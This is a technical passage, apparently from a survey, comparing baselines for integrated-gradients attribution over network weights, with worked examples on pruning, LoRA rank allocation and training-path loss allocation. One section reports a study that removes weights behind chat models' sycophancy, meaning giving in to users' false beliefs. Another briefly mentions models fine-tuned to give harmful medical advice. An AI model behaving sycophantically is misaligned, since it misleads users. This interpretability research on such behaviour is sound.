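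Their own method, SynFlow, deletes weights in 100 rounds and recomputes the scores after each one. As a layer shrinks, its remaining weights score higher, which protects the layer from disappearing. SynFlow uses no data. To get the quantity it measures, it replaces every weight with its absolute value, multiplies the layers together and adds up the result. This sum is homogeneous of degree L, so a SynFlow score is L times the integrated gradient from zero. Across 12 combinations of architecture and dataset, SynFlow kept more accuracy than competing methods once fewer than about one weight in 30 remained.

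### Weights that feed a normalization

Many networks rescale activations to a standard size partway through the calculation, which causes a different problem. Query-key normalization is one example. In attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, a query matrix W turns the activation x at one position into a query vector q = Wx. The model compares this vector with key vectors from other positions to determine where to take information from. *IMU-1* (2026), a paper on training small language models, explains that queries and keys can grow during training until the attention softmax saturates. To prevent this, the model divides each query and key vector by its root mean square (RMS), a measure of its size.

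Doubling W doubles both q and its RMS, so the normalized query stays the same. The model's output therefore does not change when the whole group of weights grows or shrinks by a positive factor c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

Σ θᵢ · ∂f/∂θᵢ over the group = 0

This holds at every point on the path αθ with α above zero, so the group's scores sum to zero however much the model depends on its queries. The design determines which weights form a group. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes a layerwise version, which uses one normalization factor for the whole query vector, from a headwise version, which uses a separate factor for each attention head (one of the units that work in parallel within a layer). The scores sum to zero over the whole query matrix in the layerwise version and over each head's share of the matrix in the headwise version.

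Tanaka and colleagues derive the same result for batch normalization, which standardizes a neuron's values across a batch of examples. The result holds only when batch normalization computes its statistics from the current activations. SynFlow scores are never negative, so if they summed to zero, every score in the group would be zero. The researchers avoid this by switching batch normalization to stored statistics, which query-key normalization does not have.

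Shrinking only the group makes matters worse. Take f = w₁/√(w₁² + w₂²) at (3, 4), where f = 0.6. Weight times gradient is 0.384 for w₁ and −0.384 for w₂. At α(3, 4), both gradients are 1/α times as large as at (3, 4), so

IG₁ = 0.384 · ∫₀¹ dα/α and IG₂ = −0.384 · ∫₀¹ dα/α

Both integrals are infinite. A computer will still return finite numbers, but they depend on the grid: ±1.73 with 50 points, ±1.99 with 100 and ±2.87 with 1,000. They keep growing even though f always lies between −1 and 1. Completeness is not guaranteed, because f stays at 0.6 along the line and is undefined at zero.

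Real models add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, as in the *SwiftQK* formula. According to *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026), modern language models commonly use this form rather than exact normalization. Adding ε makes the scores finite and restores completeness, but the sizes of the scores then depend on a constant unrelated to what the network learned. In the example, adding ε = 10⁻⁶ to the sum of squares gives scores of 3.75 and −3.15, while ε = 10⁻¹² gives 6.41 and −5.81. Both pairs sum to 0.6. With the larger ε, half of the increase in f happens before α reaches 0.00012, so a 50-point grid, which starts at 0.02, misses it.

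When all the weights shrink together, individual scores usually stay finite, because the later weights also shrink, which cancels the factor 1/α. The group's total is still zero if the normalization is exact.

### Pruning one neuron at a time

Pruning gives a clear reason to compare a weight with zero, because deleting a weight sets it to zero. In *SInGE*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) adapted integrated gradients to choose which neurons to delete from image classifiers. They object that ranking neurons by weight size ignores how sensitive the output is to them. Gradients measure sensitivity, but only for small changes, and deletion is a large change.

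SInGE shrinks one neuron's weights W in steps, multiplying them each time by a constant μ such as 0.9 or 0.95, while the rest of the network stays the same. The neuron's score is

Σₛ ‖μˢW‖ · ‖∇F(μˢW)‖, with s running from 0 to S

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and ∇F is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that neuron's weights. Up to a constant factor, the sum approximates the length of W times the average length of the gradient on the way to zero. Lengths have no sign, so the scores do not satisfy completeness.

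Scoring a neuron by the length of W times the average length of the gradient suits pruning. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this score is at least as large as the change in a single output from deleting the neuron, so a low score is good evidence that the neuron is safe to delete. A high score does not prove that the network needs the neuron, but mistakenly keeping a neuron does less harm than mistakenly deleting one.

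Yvinec and colleagues compared several scores on ResNet-56, a classifier with 852,000 parameters. It reaches 93.46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives its percentage accuracy after pruning.

| Parameters removed | Size of weights | Gradient | Size × gradient | SInGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 42.35 | 77.68 | 92.36 | 93.23 |
| 85% | 19.13 | 28.31 | 90.28 | 92.80 |
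| 90% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 85.38 |

The most important comparison here is between the last two columns, because SInGE adds the path to size × gradient. The path makes little difference at 75 per cent but a very large one at 90 per cent, where the other methods do no better than guessing. However, some of the gap in the last row may come from retraining. Yvinec and colleagues label these results as accuracy without fine-tuning, but their comparison of fine-tuning schedules gives the same figure, 85.38, as the result of 1,000 training steps.

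The path can help here, even though it adds nothing in the simple ReLU network, because only one neuron shrinks and the balance between it and its neighbours changes along the path. In ResNet-56, Yvinec and colleagues found neurons whose gradients were small at first and rose sharply as the weights approached zero. A local score would have marked these neurons as safe to delete. Yvinec and colleagues also merged batch normalization into the neighbouring weights before scoring, which avoids the zero-sum problem.

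On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, SInGE removed 51 per cent of ResNet-50's parameters while accuracy fell only from 76.15 to 76.05 per cent. Accuracy was 73.77 per cent when it removed 90 per cent of the parameters by deleting individual weights instead of whole neurons. MobileNet V2 is a compact network that is harder to prune, and its accuracy fell from 71.80 to 70.01 per cent after it lost half its parameters. SInGE alternates pruning with fine-tuning, so these results reflect the fine-tuning as well as the scores.

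### A path that only seems to start from zero

*IGU-LoRA* also describes its baseline as zero, but its path does not start at zero weights. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains an update ΔW, so that the model uses W₀ + ΔW. The update is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, the rank, limits the update's complexity. *IGU-LoRA* starts with a high rank for every update and uses integrated gradients to decide where to reduce it.

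The paper's path starts at the pretrained weights W₀, although its description, from "a baseline (e.g., zero) to the actual trained weights", sounds like it starts at an all-zero network. In the formula, ΔW starts at zero, which leaves the model's weights at W₀. The paper scores the factors that make up ΔW rather than ΔW itself, but shrinking those factors to zero also leads back to W₀. Its results are therefore not evidence for or against an all-zero baseline.

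The experiments in *IGU-LoRA* give some evidence about whether a path is worth computing. With Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, *IGU-LoRA* averages 59.17 per cent on five reasoning datasets. Ordinary LoRA averages 56.57, and AdaLoRA, which also adjusts ranks but uses local gradients, averages 57.67. Removing the path from *IGU-LoRA* lowers accuracy from 82.45 to 81.87 per cent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 34.16 to 33.76 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That is about 19 of 3,270 questions on BoolQ and 5 of 1,319 on GSM8K, so most of the advantage over AdaLoRA seems to come from something other than the path.

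The comparison may also understate the value of the path. To save time, the method samples one interior point per batch. Its printed formula adds the gradients at the two ends of the path to twice the gradient at that point, so the ends get half of the weight. The formula in the proof of accuracy also multiplies the interior term by N − 1, so with the paper's N of 20, the ends would get only 5 per cent. If the experiments followed the printed formula, they mostly tested the ends of the path.

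### Deleting the weights behind sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to go along with a user's false beliefs. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, looked for the weights that support it in two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model they collected 512 cases in which it abandoned a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. If ℓ is the loss on the sycophantic reply, the score of weight w is

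−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

This estimates how much setting w to zero would raise ℓ, making the reply less likely. It is a first-order score with a zero baseline and the sign reversed, so it does not integrate along a path.

The researchers computed a second score on ordinary questions and instructions, and protected the weights that mattered most for those. They then converted the remaining sycophancy scores to percentile ranks within each matrix, because the scale of raw scores can differ between matrices. This also prevents small matrices from dominating the ranking because of their size. Finally, they set the 1,000 top-ranked weights, out of billions, to zero.

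On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, the rate at which Llama gave in to the user fell from 57.4 to 37.5 per cent, and Qwen's rate fell from 51.3 to 29.4. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar magnitude from the same matrices left the rates at 57.4 and 50.8. On a dataset not used to choose the weights, Llama's rate fell from 58.9 to 39.0 per cent. Performance on general tests mostly changed little, though Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 67.9 to 64.3.

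This is strong evidence that the selected weights matter for sycophancy, but they also serve other purposes. The pruned models moved less towards the right answer when a reliable source pointed them to it from a wrong one. The shift in log-odds fell from 6.14 to 2.86 in Llama and from 24.86 to 18.72 in Qwen. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 per cent when the original selection was repeated with fresh examples.

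The scores also treat each weight separately. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that two weights with small scores may have a large joint effect, and that two with large scores may partly duplicate each other. They use the scores only to choose the weights, and base their conclusions on the effect of deleting them. Integrated gradients could divide that effect exactly among the 1,000 weights by shrinking only those weights to zero, but only after the group has been chosen.

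We also can't tell from the experiment whether fine-tuning created the sycophancy, because setting a weight to zero removes both its pretrained value and whatever fine-tuning added. Separating the two would require resetting the weights to their pretrained values instead.

### Is zero a meaningful comparison?

The obvious objection to an all-zero baseline is that nobody would use a network with no abilities. Zero causes trouble even for images, where a black picture is a natural baseline. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that pixels close to zero get almost no score, so the method tends to miss dark objects. Similarly, if fine-tuning switches off a connection by setting its weight to zero, that weight gets a score of zero, even if switching it off was the most important change fine-tuning made.

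One defense of the zero baseline is that zero has a clearer meaning for a weight than for a pixel. Setting a weight to zero removes the connection, whereas a black pixel is still part of the picture. An engineer deciding whether to delete a neuron needs to know how the network would behave without it, and setting the neuron's weights to zero produces that network.

This reply is convincing for pruning, where only a chosen group of weights shrinks and the rest keep their trained values, so the baseline is a working model with some parts missing. It does not justify shrinking all the weights at once, because nobody prunes a whole network. The main practical argument for the all-zero baseline is that it requires only the target model, which helps when the developer has not released the pretrained weights. For studying fine-tuning, however, this baseline has a serious drawback, because the scores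 also cover everything the model learned in pretraining and do not separate it from what the model learned in fine-tuning.

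## Random initialization as the baseline

If the path starts from θ₀, the network's weights before its first training step, the scores sum to f(θ) − f(θ₀), so they cover everything that training changed. For a fine-tuned language model, this is the combined effect of pretraining and fine-tuning.

The total attribution from a random initialization is often close to the total from zero weights, because both networks predict at about chance level. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* that small random weights give a loss of about ln k on a problem with k classes, almost the same as zero weights. How that total is divided among the weights can differ more. A weight that training moved to zero can get credit for the change, which it could not with a zero baseline. Weights that kept their starting values get zero credit, as does any weight that equals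 its baseline value.

Some layers seem to work well with their starting values. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers, reset one layer at a time to its initial weights, and tested the result without retraining. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), resetting the first layer greatly hurt performance, while resetting any other layer had very little effect. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict how much resetting it hurt performance.

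### The run's own starting weights or a fresh draw

"Random initialization" can mean the weights a training run started from, or new weights drawn from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues tested both. In the MNIST network, replacing any single layer's weights with newly drawn ones reduced accuracy to chance, even for layers that could be reset to their own initial weights with little loss.

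Residual networks (ResNets), in which information can bypass each block of layers, were more robust. The blocks that still worked well when reset to their own initial weights also worked well with newly drawn random weights, probably because the bypass carries most of the signal. In ResNet-152, resetting one block to its own initial weights raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 8.54 to 8.74 per cent on average. But when all the robust layers were reset together, the network no longer classified well.

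A fresh draw is a poor match for the target because the hidden units in a layer are interchangeable. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 256 units can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁰ equivalent ways. Each trained unit develops from the random weights that were in its position when training began, and a fresh draw puts unrelated weights there.

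For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, A and B, and each multiplies the input by w and then by v. For an input of 1, the output is f = w_A·v_A + w_B·v_B. Training moves A's weights (w, v) from (1, 1) to (3, 2) and leaves B's at (1, −1), so the output rises from 0 to 5. With the run's own initialization as the baseline, integrated gradients gives A's two weights scores of 3 and 2, and gives both of B's weights 0.

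If we swap the two units in the baseline, A starts at (1, −1) and B at (1, 1). This baseline computes the same function and is equally likely to be drawn at random. The scores still sum to 5, but A's total is now 7 and B's is −2, even though training never changed B.

The problem is worst where training moves the weights only a little. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of σ and training moves a weight by 0.1σ, its trained value typically differs from a fresh random draw by about 1.4σ, which is 14 times as far as it moved in training. The weight's score then mostly reflects the difference between two unrelated random numbers.

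Plots of the loss along the path do not show this. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) drew lines from 15 unrelated initializations to a trained network, using an MNIST classifier and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. In both cases, the loss behaved much as it did on the line from the network's own initialization. But the loss only tracks the sum of the scores, and the two-unit example shows that individual scores can change while their sum stays the same.

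The loss curves from fresh draws and from the run's own starting weights do not always match, either. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) found that they also matched on MNIST. On a dataset of points arranged in spirals, however, the loss rose partway along the line, and rose higher from fresh draws.

### What lies on the straight line

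The networks on the line between θ₀ and θ determine the scores, and researchers had studied them before anyone used them for attribution. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) computed the loss at points along this line for seven kinds of model. On MNIST, the loss fell smoothly in a nearly convex curve, apart from a flat stretch at the start. Such a curve suits integrated gradients because a modest number of points captures it.

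Larger networks behave differently. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment with 100 points on each line. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the loss had not fallen at all by the last point before the trained weights, so the whole improvement came in roughly the last hundredth of the line.

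A grid of 50 evenly spaced points has only one point in that last hundredth of the path, the target itself. The gradient of the training loss may be close to zero there, so the scores would probably miss most of the fall in loss. Comparing the sum of the scores with f(θ) − f(θ₀) would reveal the error. Placing more points near the end and weighting each one by the length of path it represents would fix it.

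Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the biases in the last layer, which favour some classes over others whatever the input. These biases grow as α, the fraction of the path covered, while the part of the output that depends on the input grows roughly as α^r in a network with r layers and small initial weights. Halfway along the path in a 16-layer network, the biases are at half strength while the input-dependent part is at 1/65,536 of its final size, so the network assigns every input to the class with the largest bias. When they trained networks without biases, the plateau in the error rate became much shorter or disappeared.

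Their explanation also links this baseline to the previous one. If the initial weights are small compared with the trained ones, the path from θ₀ runs close to the path from zero, so integrating along it may again give little more than multiplying each weight by its local gradient.

The loss can also rise along the line before it falls. Lucas and colleagues found that it usually fell steadily, but that large learning rates, batch normalization and adaptive optimizers such as Adam often produced bumps. Networks trained with Adam had bumps 3.2 times as often as those trained with stochastic gradient descent. Bumps were also more common when the weights had moved further. Language models are usually trained with Adam or one of its variants, but the loss fell steadily for the one language model in the study, a RoBERTa trained on Esperanto.

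A bump in the loss along the path does not affect completeness, because the rise and the later fall cancel in the total. But they may not cancel for each weight, so individual scores can partly reflect networks on the path that are worse than the untrained one.

Batch normalization also complicates the method, because the statistics stored in the trained model do not fit the blended networks. Lucas and colleagues recomputed the statistics at each of their 50 points with a full pass through the training data. Integrated gradients on a network with batch normalization would need the same correction.

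Vlaar and Frankle moved one block of a ResNet-18 at a time from its initial to its final weights while the others kept their trained values. The loss fell steadily for some blocks and rose first for others, even though it stayed mostly flat when the whole network was moved together. They also found that the shape of the loss curve did not reliably predict test accuracy, so a long plateau does not mean that training went badly.

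If the initial weights are missing, using an early checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training) instead can give quite a different path from the one that starts at initialization. Frankle found that for VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the loss first rises along the line to the trained weights when the line starts from the weights at step 16, out of about 62,000 steps for VGG-16. The rise disappeared only for starting points after about step 8,000 for VGG-16 and step 2,000 for ResNet-20.

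### The path that training took

Training itself also leads from θ₀ to θ, by a much less direct route. Let L be the loss and θ(t) the weights at time t. The score of weight i along this route is

Sᵢ = ∫ [∂L(θ(t))/∂θᵢ] · [dθᵢ/dt] dt

The scores sum to L(θ) − L(θ₀), as they do on any path between these endpoints, but the individual scores can be very different from those on the straight line.

Take f = θ₁θ₂ again, with training starting at (1, 1). Suppose θ₁ first rises to 3, then θ₂ rises to 2, then θ₁ returns to 1. The output goes from 1 to 3 to 6 and back to 2. Along this path, θ₁ gets a score of 2 − 4 = −2 and θ₂ gets 3. Along the straight line from (1, 1) to (1, 2), θ₁ gets 0 and θ₂ gets 1. Both pairs sum to 1, but θ₁ gets a nonzero score only along the training path, where it changes and then returns to its initial value.

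Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, computed such scores for small image classifiers and called the method Loss Change Allocation. They measured the loss on the whole training set, although the optimizer uses only a small batch at each step. Each weight gets a score for each step, and its score for the whole run is the sum of these.

Multiplying each weight's change by its gradient at the start of the step is too crude an estimate of the change in loss. If the loss is θ² and a step takes θ from 1 to −1, the estimated fall is 4, but the loss is the same at both ends. Weights overshoot like this throughout training. This first-order method overestimated the fall in loss by 75 per cent in the best case and by about 1,190 per cent for ResNet-20 trained with SGD.

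Lan and colleagues instead use Simpson's rule, which weights the gradients at the start, middle and end of each step in the proportions 1, 4 and 1. In the example, these gradients are 2, 0 and −2, so the estimated change is correctly 0. If the scores for a step differ from the true change in loss by 0.001 or more, they divide the step more finely. They require the total error over a run to stay below 1 per cent, and the largest average error they report for any set-up is 0.27 per cent.

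The scores showed that learning is very noisy. In any one step, an average of 50 to 58 per cent of the weights with nonzero scores helped, meaning that their movement lowered the loss, while the rest raised it. Most weights switched between helping and hurting, and helped in only about half of the steps. In ResNet-20 trained with SGD, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average.

Whole layers could also raise the loss. In ten runs of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, the first and last layers did so consistently over the course of training, while all the other layers lowered it. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates lagged behind changes in other layers. Their optimizer used momentum, which mixes old gradients into each update, so the information in an update was nine steps old on average. When they shortened this delay for the last layer only, its effect on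 the loss improved almost in proportion, and neighbouring layers started to raise the loss instead.

Keeping the last layer at its initial weights gave a lower final loss, which supports the diagnosis. Doing the same with the first layer didn't lower the loss, because other layers then helped less. A harmful score therefore doesn't guarantee that training would have gone better without that layer's changes. The pattern also isn't universal, since every layer helped in two simpler MNIST networks trained with SGD.

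The straight-line path compares two models, and anyone who has both sets of weights can compute its scores. The training path describes how one run got from the first model to the second, so two runs with the same endpoints could give different scores. The training path also takes far more compute. ResNet-20 has only 273,066 trainable weights, yet the gradient calculations took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor, or more than a day for the 5,000 steps.

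*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) had already used the same integral to stop networks from forgetting. The method scores the weights while the network learns one task, then penalizes changes to the most important ones while it learns the next. To save compute, it uses the gradient from the current small batch, which inflates the scores. In plain SGD, each weight's change is −η times that gradient, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying the change by the same gradient gives −η times the gradient squared, which counts as helpful even if the gradient was pure noise. The method is still in use, for example in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026).

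Other researchers have changed the starting point or the way they divide up the loss:

- Wiewel and Yang (2019), in *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, start when the network switches to a new task and divide the rise in its loss on the old one. When the new task added classes to the same output layer, the last layers accounted for most of the forgetting.
- Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, divide the change among directions in weight space instead of single weights. They use the result to find groups of examples whose loss changes in similar ways during training.
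- Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, integrate along the straight line within a single optimizer step. They split the change in loss between the current gradient and the momentum left over from earlier ones, so their scores belong to parts of the update and not to individual weights.

### Averaging over many starting points

In the two-weight network, the rankings depended on the random seed, which is a reason to average over many initializations. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) average over baselines for inputs in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They use expected gradients, which draws a random baseline from the dataset and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input. It beat ordinary integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, mostly by small margins.

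The version for weights draws θ′ from the distribution of initial weights:

EGᵢ(θ) = average over θ′ and α of (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ) · ∂f(θ′ + α(θ − θ′))/∂θᵢ

Each draw requires only one gradient, rather than gradients along a full path. The scores sum to f(θ) minus the average of f over untrained networks. The method requires only the distribution of the initial weights, which is easier to find out than the weights themselves.

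Averaging scores over random initializations reduces the dependence on any one draw, but it may not add much to the zero baseline. In the two-weight network with target (2, 3), the score of θ₁ from a start at (θ′₁, θ′₂) is (2 − θ′₁)(θ′₂ + 3)/2. If the starting weights are independent and average zero, the scores of θ₁ and θ₂ both average 3, the same as their scores from the zero baseline. The average scores also match the zero-baseline scores for any output of a deep network without biases or activation functions, because each term in the output is then a product of one weight from each layer.

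A loss also has curvature in each single weight, which adds a second term. Suppose the loss is quadratic with its minimum at the trained weights θ, and let Hᵢⱼ be its second derivative with respect to weights i and j. If the starting weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ², the average score is

−½ · θᵢ · Σⱼ Hᵢⱼθⱼ − ½ · σ² · Hᵢᵢ

The first term is the score with zero weights as the baseline. The second depends on how sharply the loss curves in weight i and on the spread of the initial weights, but not on what happened during this run. The formula is only a guide, because real losses are not quadratic as far out as a random initialization. It suggests that averaging over fresh random initializations measures how sensitive the trained model is to its weights more than it measures what training did to them.

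Zenke and colleagues derive the average score for the training path, assuming that the starting points scatter evenly around the trained weights and that gradient descent in very small steps leads from each of them to the same minimum. Under these assumptions, the average reduces to the curvature term alone, as it does for the straight line. The two paths therefore give the same average score, though their scores generally differ for any one starting point.

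### Averaging around the trained weights

Payne and colleagues average gradients over a ball around the trained weights. This method needs no starting point, so its scores don't have to add up to a particular total. The researchers choose the radius of the ball and also average over a set of inputs.

This average has a weakness when the measured quantity is a loss. If the loss were exactly quadratic around the trained weights, the gradients on opposite sides of the ball would cancel and every weight would score zero. Payne and colleagues also compute the variance of the sampled gradients, which would not cancel, and two other statistics of those gradients, stability and consistency.

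They tested the measures by pruning a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, removing the same proportion of parameters from every layer except the last. Removing the parameters with the highest average gradient or gradient variance hurt performance more than random pruning did at all three radii tested. Stability identified important parameters when the radius was large and unimportant ones when it was small. The choice of radius can therefore reverse the meaning of a score, much as the choice of baseline can in integrated gradients.

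In another experiment, Payne and colleagues computed the scores from images of a single CIFAR-10 class and pruned the parameters that ranked highest. That class's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to zero, while the overall F1 score was still about 0.60. Losing one class out of ten should lower the overall score by a tenth or slightly more. Unless the unpruned model was fairly weak, the F1 scores of other classes must have fallen too.

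These results show that the scores help identify which parameters matter in the trained model. The scores can't identify what training changed, because the calculation uses only the trained model.

### When initialization is the right baseline

The run's own initialization is the best baseline for finding out what training built in a model trained from scratch. Researchers who train their own small models can save the weights before the first step, or recreate them later from the random seed. They need enough points near the end of the straight line to capture the change in f. The training path is the better choice for finding out how the weights contributed as training went on, if researchers have enough compute for the gradients.

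Using a large model's own initial weights as the baseline is rarely practical, because developers seldom publish them. The Pythia language models are an exception, as their developers released the weights from step 0. Anyone can draw new initial weights if the architecture and initialization method are public, but scores from a single draw depend on an arbitrary ordering of the hidden units. Averaging over many draws removes this dependence but also loses the connection to the actual training run, and zero weights may then give similar scores with less work.

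## The pretrained model as the baseline

When the path starts at the pretrained weights, the change in each weight is its entry in the fine-tuning delta Δ, and the score of weight i is

IGᵢ(θ) = Δᵢ · ∫₀¹ [∂f(θ′ + αΔ) / ∂θᵢ] dα

For anyone studying fine-tuning this baseline looks like the obvious choice, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. The aim is to locate what fine-tuning taught, which means explaining the change in f between the pretrained and the fine-tuned model.
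2. The two models have the same architecture and receive the same inputs, so any difference in f comes from the delta.
3. By completeness, scores that start from the pretrained weights sum to exactly this difference.
4. Weights that fine-tuning did not change score zero.

If all four premises hold, this baseline divides the whole effect of fine-tuning, and nothing else, among the weights that fine-tuning changed. The last two premises follow from the formula, but the first two depend on what the researcher wants to know and how carefully they set up the comparison.

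### Testing the premises

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues defend the aim in a position paper, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026). They argue that no method of explaining a single model can separate what an update introduced from what the model did before. To illustrate this, they fine-tuned several chat models on harmful medical advice and used integrated gradients to score the words of a prompt. In the smallest model, "headache" scored highest after fine-tuning, but the score for "mild" had increased the most, which fits a model that had learned to play down symptoms.

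They also broke the model's activations down into interpretable features. Of the 20 features that shifted most, eight had become less active, and none of these eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features. Looking only at the fine-tuned model would therefore have missed what fine-tuning suppressed.

Ciaperoni and colleagues subtract one set of input scores from another and call the result mainly correlational. Scoring weights doesn't require this subtraction, because the scores along a path from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one already divide the difference between the two models among the weights.

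*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same premise about the delta, and copies parts of a specialized language model into its base model to find where an ability resides. The premise holds only if both models get the same inputs. Developers often introduce a new prompt template during fine-tuning, and if each model gets its own template, part of the change in f comes from the prompt. They may also add tokens to the vocabulary, which gives the fine-tuned model rows of weights that the pretrained model lacks. The sensible baseline for those rows is their values when fine-tuning began.

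Completeness gives the right total, but other baselines would give the same total. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled the 8,960 hidden units in one layer of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The layer's output stayed the same apart from rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and the fine-tuned model's fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. A similarity of 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. Using the shuffled model as the baseline would keep the total right but distort the individual scores, as swapping two units did in the earlier example.

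The fourth premise rules out the shuffled model if fine-tuning left some of the shuffled weights unchanged, since these would no longer score zero. The premise matters less when fine-tuning changes nearly every weight. Wang compared the weight tensors (the separate arrays in which a model's weights are stored) before and after fine-tuning. All 291 tensors in Llama-3.1-8B had changed, as had all but 2 of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B. A single changed entry makes a tensor count as different, so we can't tell from these figures how many individual weights changed.

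Even if fine-tuning changed every weight, the pretrained model would have another advantage over a shuffled copy. Fine-tuning started from the pretrained model, so it is the only baseline whose difference from the fine-tuned model is the sum of all the fine-tuning updates.

### When both weights move

In the earlier two-weight example, fine-tuning changed only θ₂, so θ₂ received the whole score. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights at once, and the method has to divide their joint effect among them. Let f = θ₁θ₂ again, and suppose fine-tuning moves the weights from (2, 1) to (2.5, 3), which raises the output from 2 to 7.5.

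Along the straight line, θ₂ averages 2 and θ₁ averages 2.25. The scores are therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1 for θ₁ and 2 × 2.25 = 4.5 for θ₂, which sum to the full rise of 5.5.

We can compare these scores with two direct tests. Grafting copies a fine-tuned weight into the pretrained model and measures how much f increases. Resetting returns a weight in the fine-tuned model to its pretrained value and measures how much f decreases.

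| | θ₁ | θ₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from grafting this weight alone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Integrated-gradients score | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Loss from resetting this weight alone | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 |

Each score is exactly halfway between the gain and the loss because the two changes interact. When both are present, they add an extra 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the output, and integrated gradients gives each weight half of it. Grafting one weight alone never produces this extra output, so the gains add up to 1 less than the total change in output. The losses add up to 1 more than the total because resetting either weight removes all of the extra output, which is therefore counted twice.

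First-order scores match the two tests here because f is linear in each weight taken alone. The gradient at the pretrained end gives (0.5, 4), the same as grafting, and the gradient at the fine-tuned end gives (1.5, 5), the same as resetting. Sun and colleagues use the gradient at the pretrained end to screen many neurons, because grafting each one separately would take too long.

Integrated gradients does not split every interaction evenly. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that when f is expanded around the baseline as a sum of products of the changes in the variables, integrated gradients divides each product in proportion to the exponents. A term like Δ₁²Δ₂ goes two thirds to the first variable and one third to the second. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages over every order in which the variables could change, would give each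 of them half.

For f = θ₁²θ₂ and the same change in weights, the output rises by 14.75. The integrated gradients scores are about 4.58 for θ₁ and 10.17 for θ₂, while the averages of grafting and resetting are 4.5 and 10.25. The gap is small because it is proportional to the square of the change in θ₁, which is small.

With three or more weights, the averages of grafting and resetting no longer sum to the change in output. If f = θ₁θ₂θ₃ and every weight goes from 1 to 2, the output rises by 7 and integrated gradients gives each weight a score of 7/3. Grafting one weight raises the output by 1 and resetting one lowers it by 4, so each weight's average is 2.5 and the three averages sum to 7.5. The integrated gradients scores do equal the Shapley values here, as they do whenever no weight appears more than once in any product.

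A more serious limitation is that opposite situations can produce the same scores. Suppose two weights each go from 0 to 1. If f = θ₁θ₂, the behaviour requires both changes. If f = θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₁θ₂, either change is enough. Both functions rise from 0 to 1, and each weight scores ½ in both. Grafting or resetting a single weight distinguishes the cases. Grafting one weight raises the first function by 0 and the second by 1, while resetting one lowers the first by 1 and the second by 0.

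Both situations seem to occur in language models. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped the key-value cache between fine-tuned models and their base models. This cache stores information about earlier tokens that a model uses as it generates text. One of their fine-tunes taught Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step even when told not to, and either the fine-tuned cache or the fine-tuned weights alone were enough to produce this behaviour. In a Qwen model that had learned to give harmful advice, the behaviour needed both the fine-tuned cache and the fine-tuned weights when the cache excluded the last token of the prompt. High scores are therefore worth following up with both tests.

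### Why the straight line is better behaved here

The path from the pretrained model is usually short. Wang measured how far fine-tuning moved the weights of eight language models, relative to the size of the pretrained weights. The average change ranged from 0.6 per cent for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B. A path from zero covers the full size of the weights.

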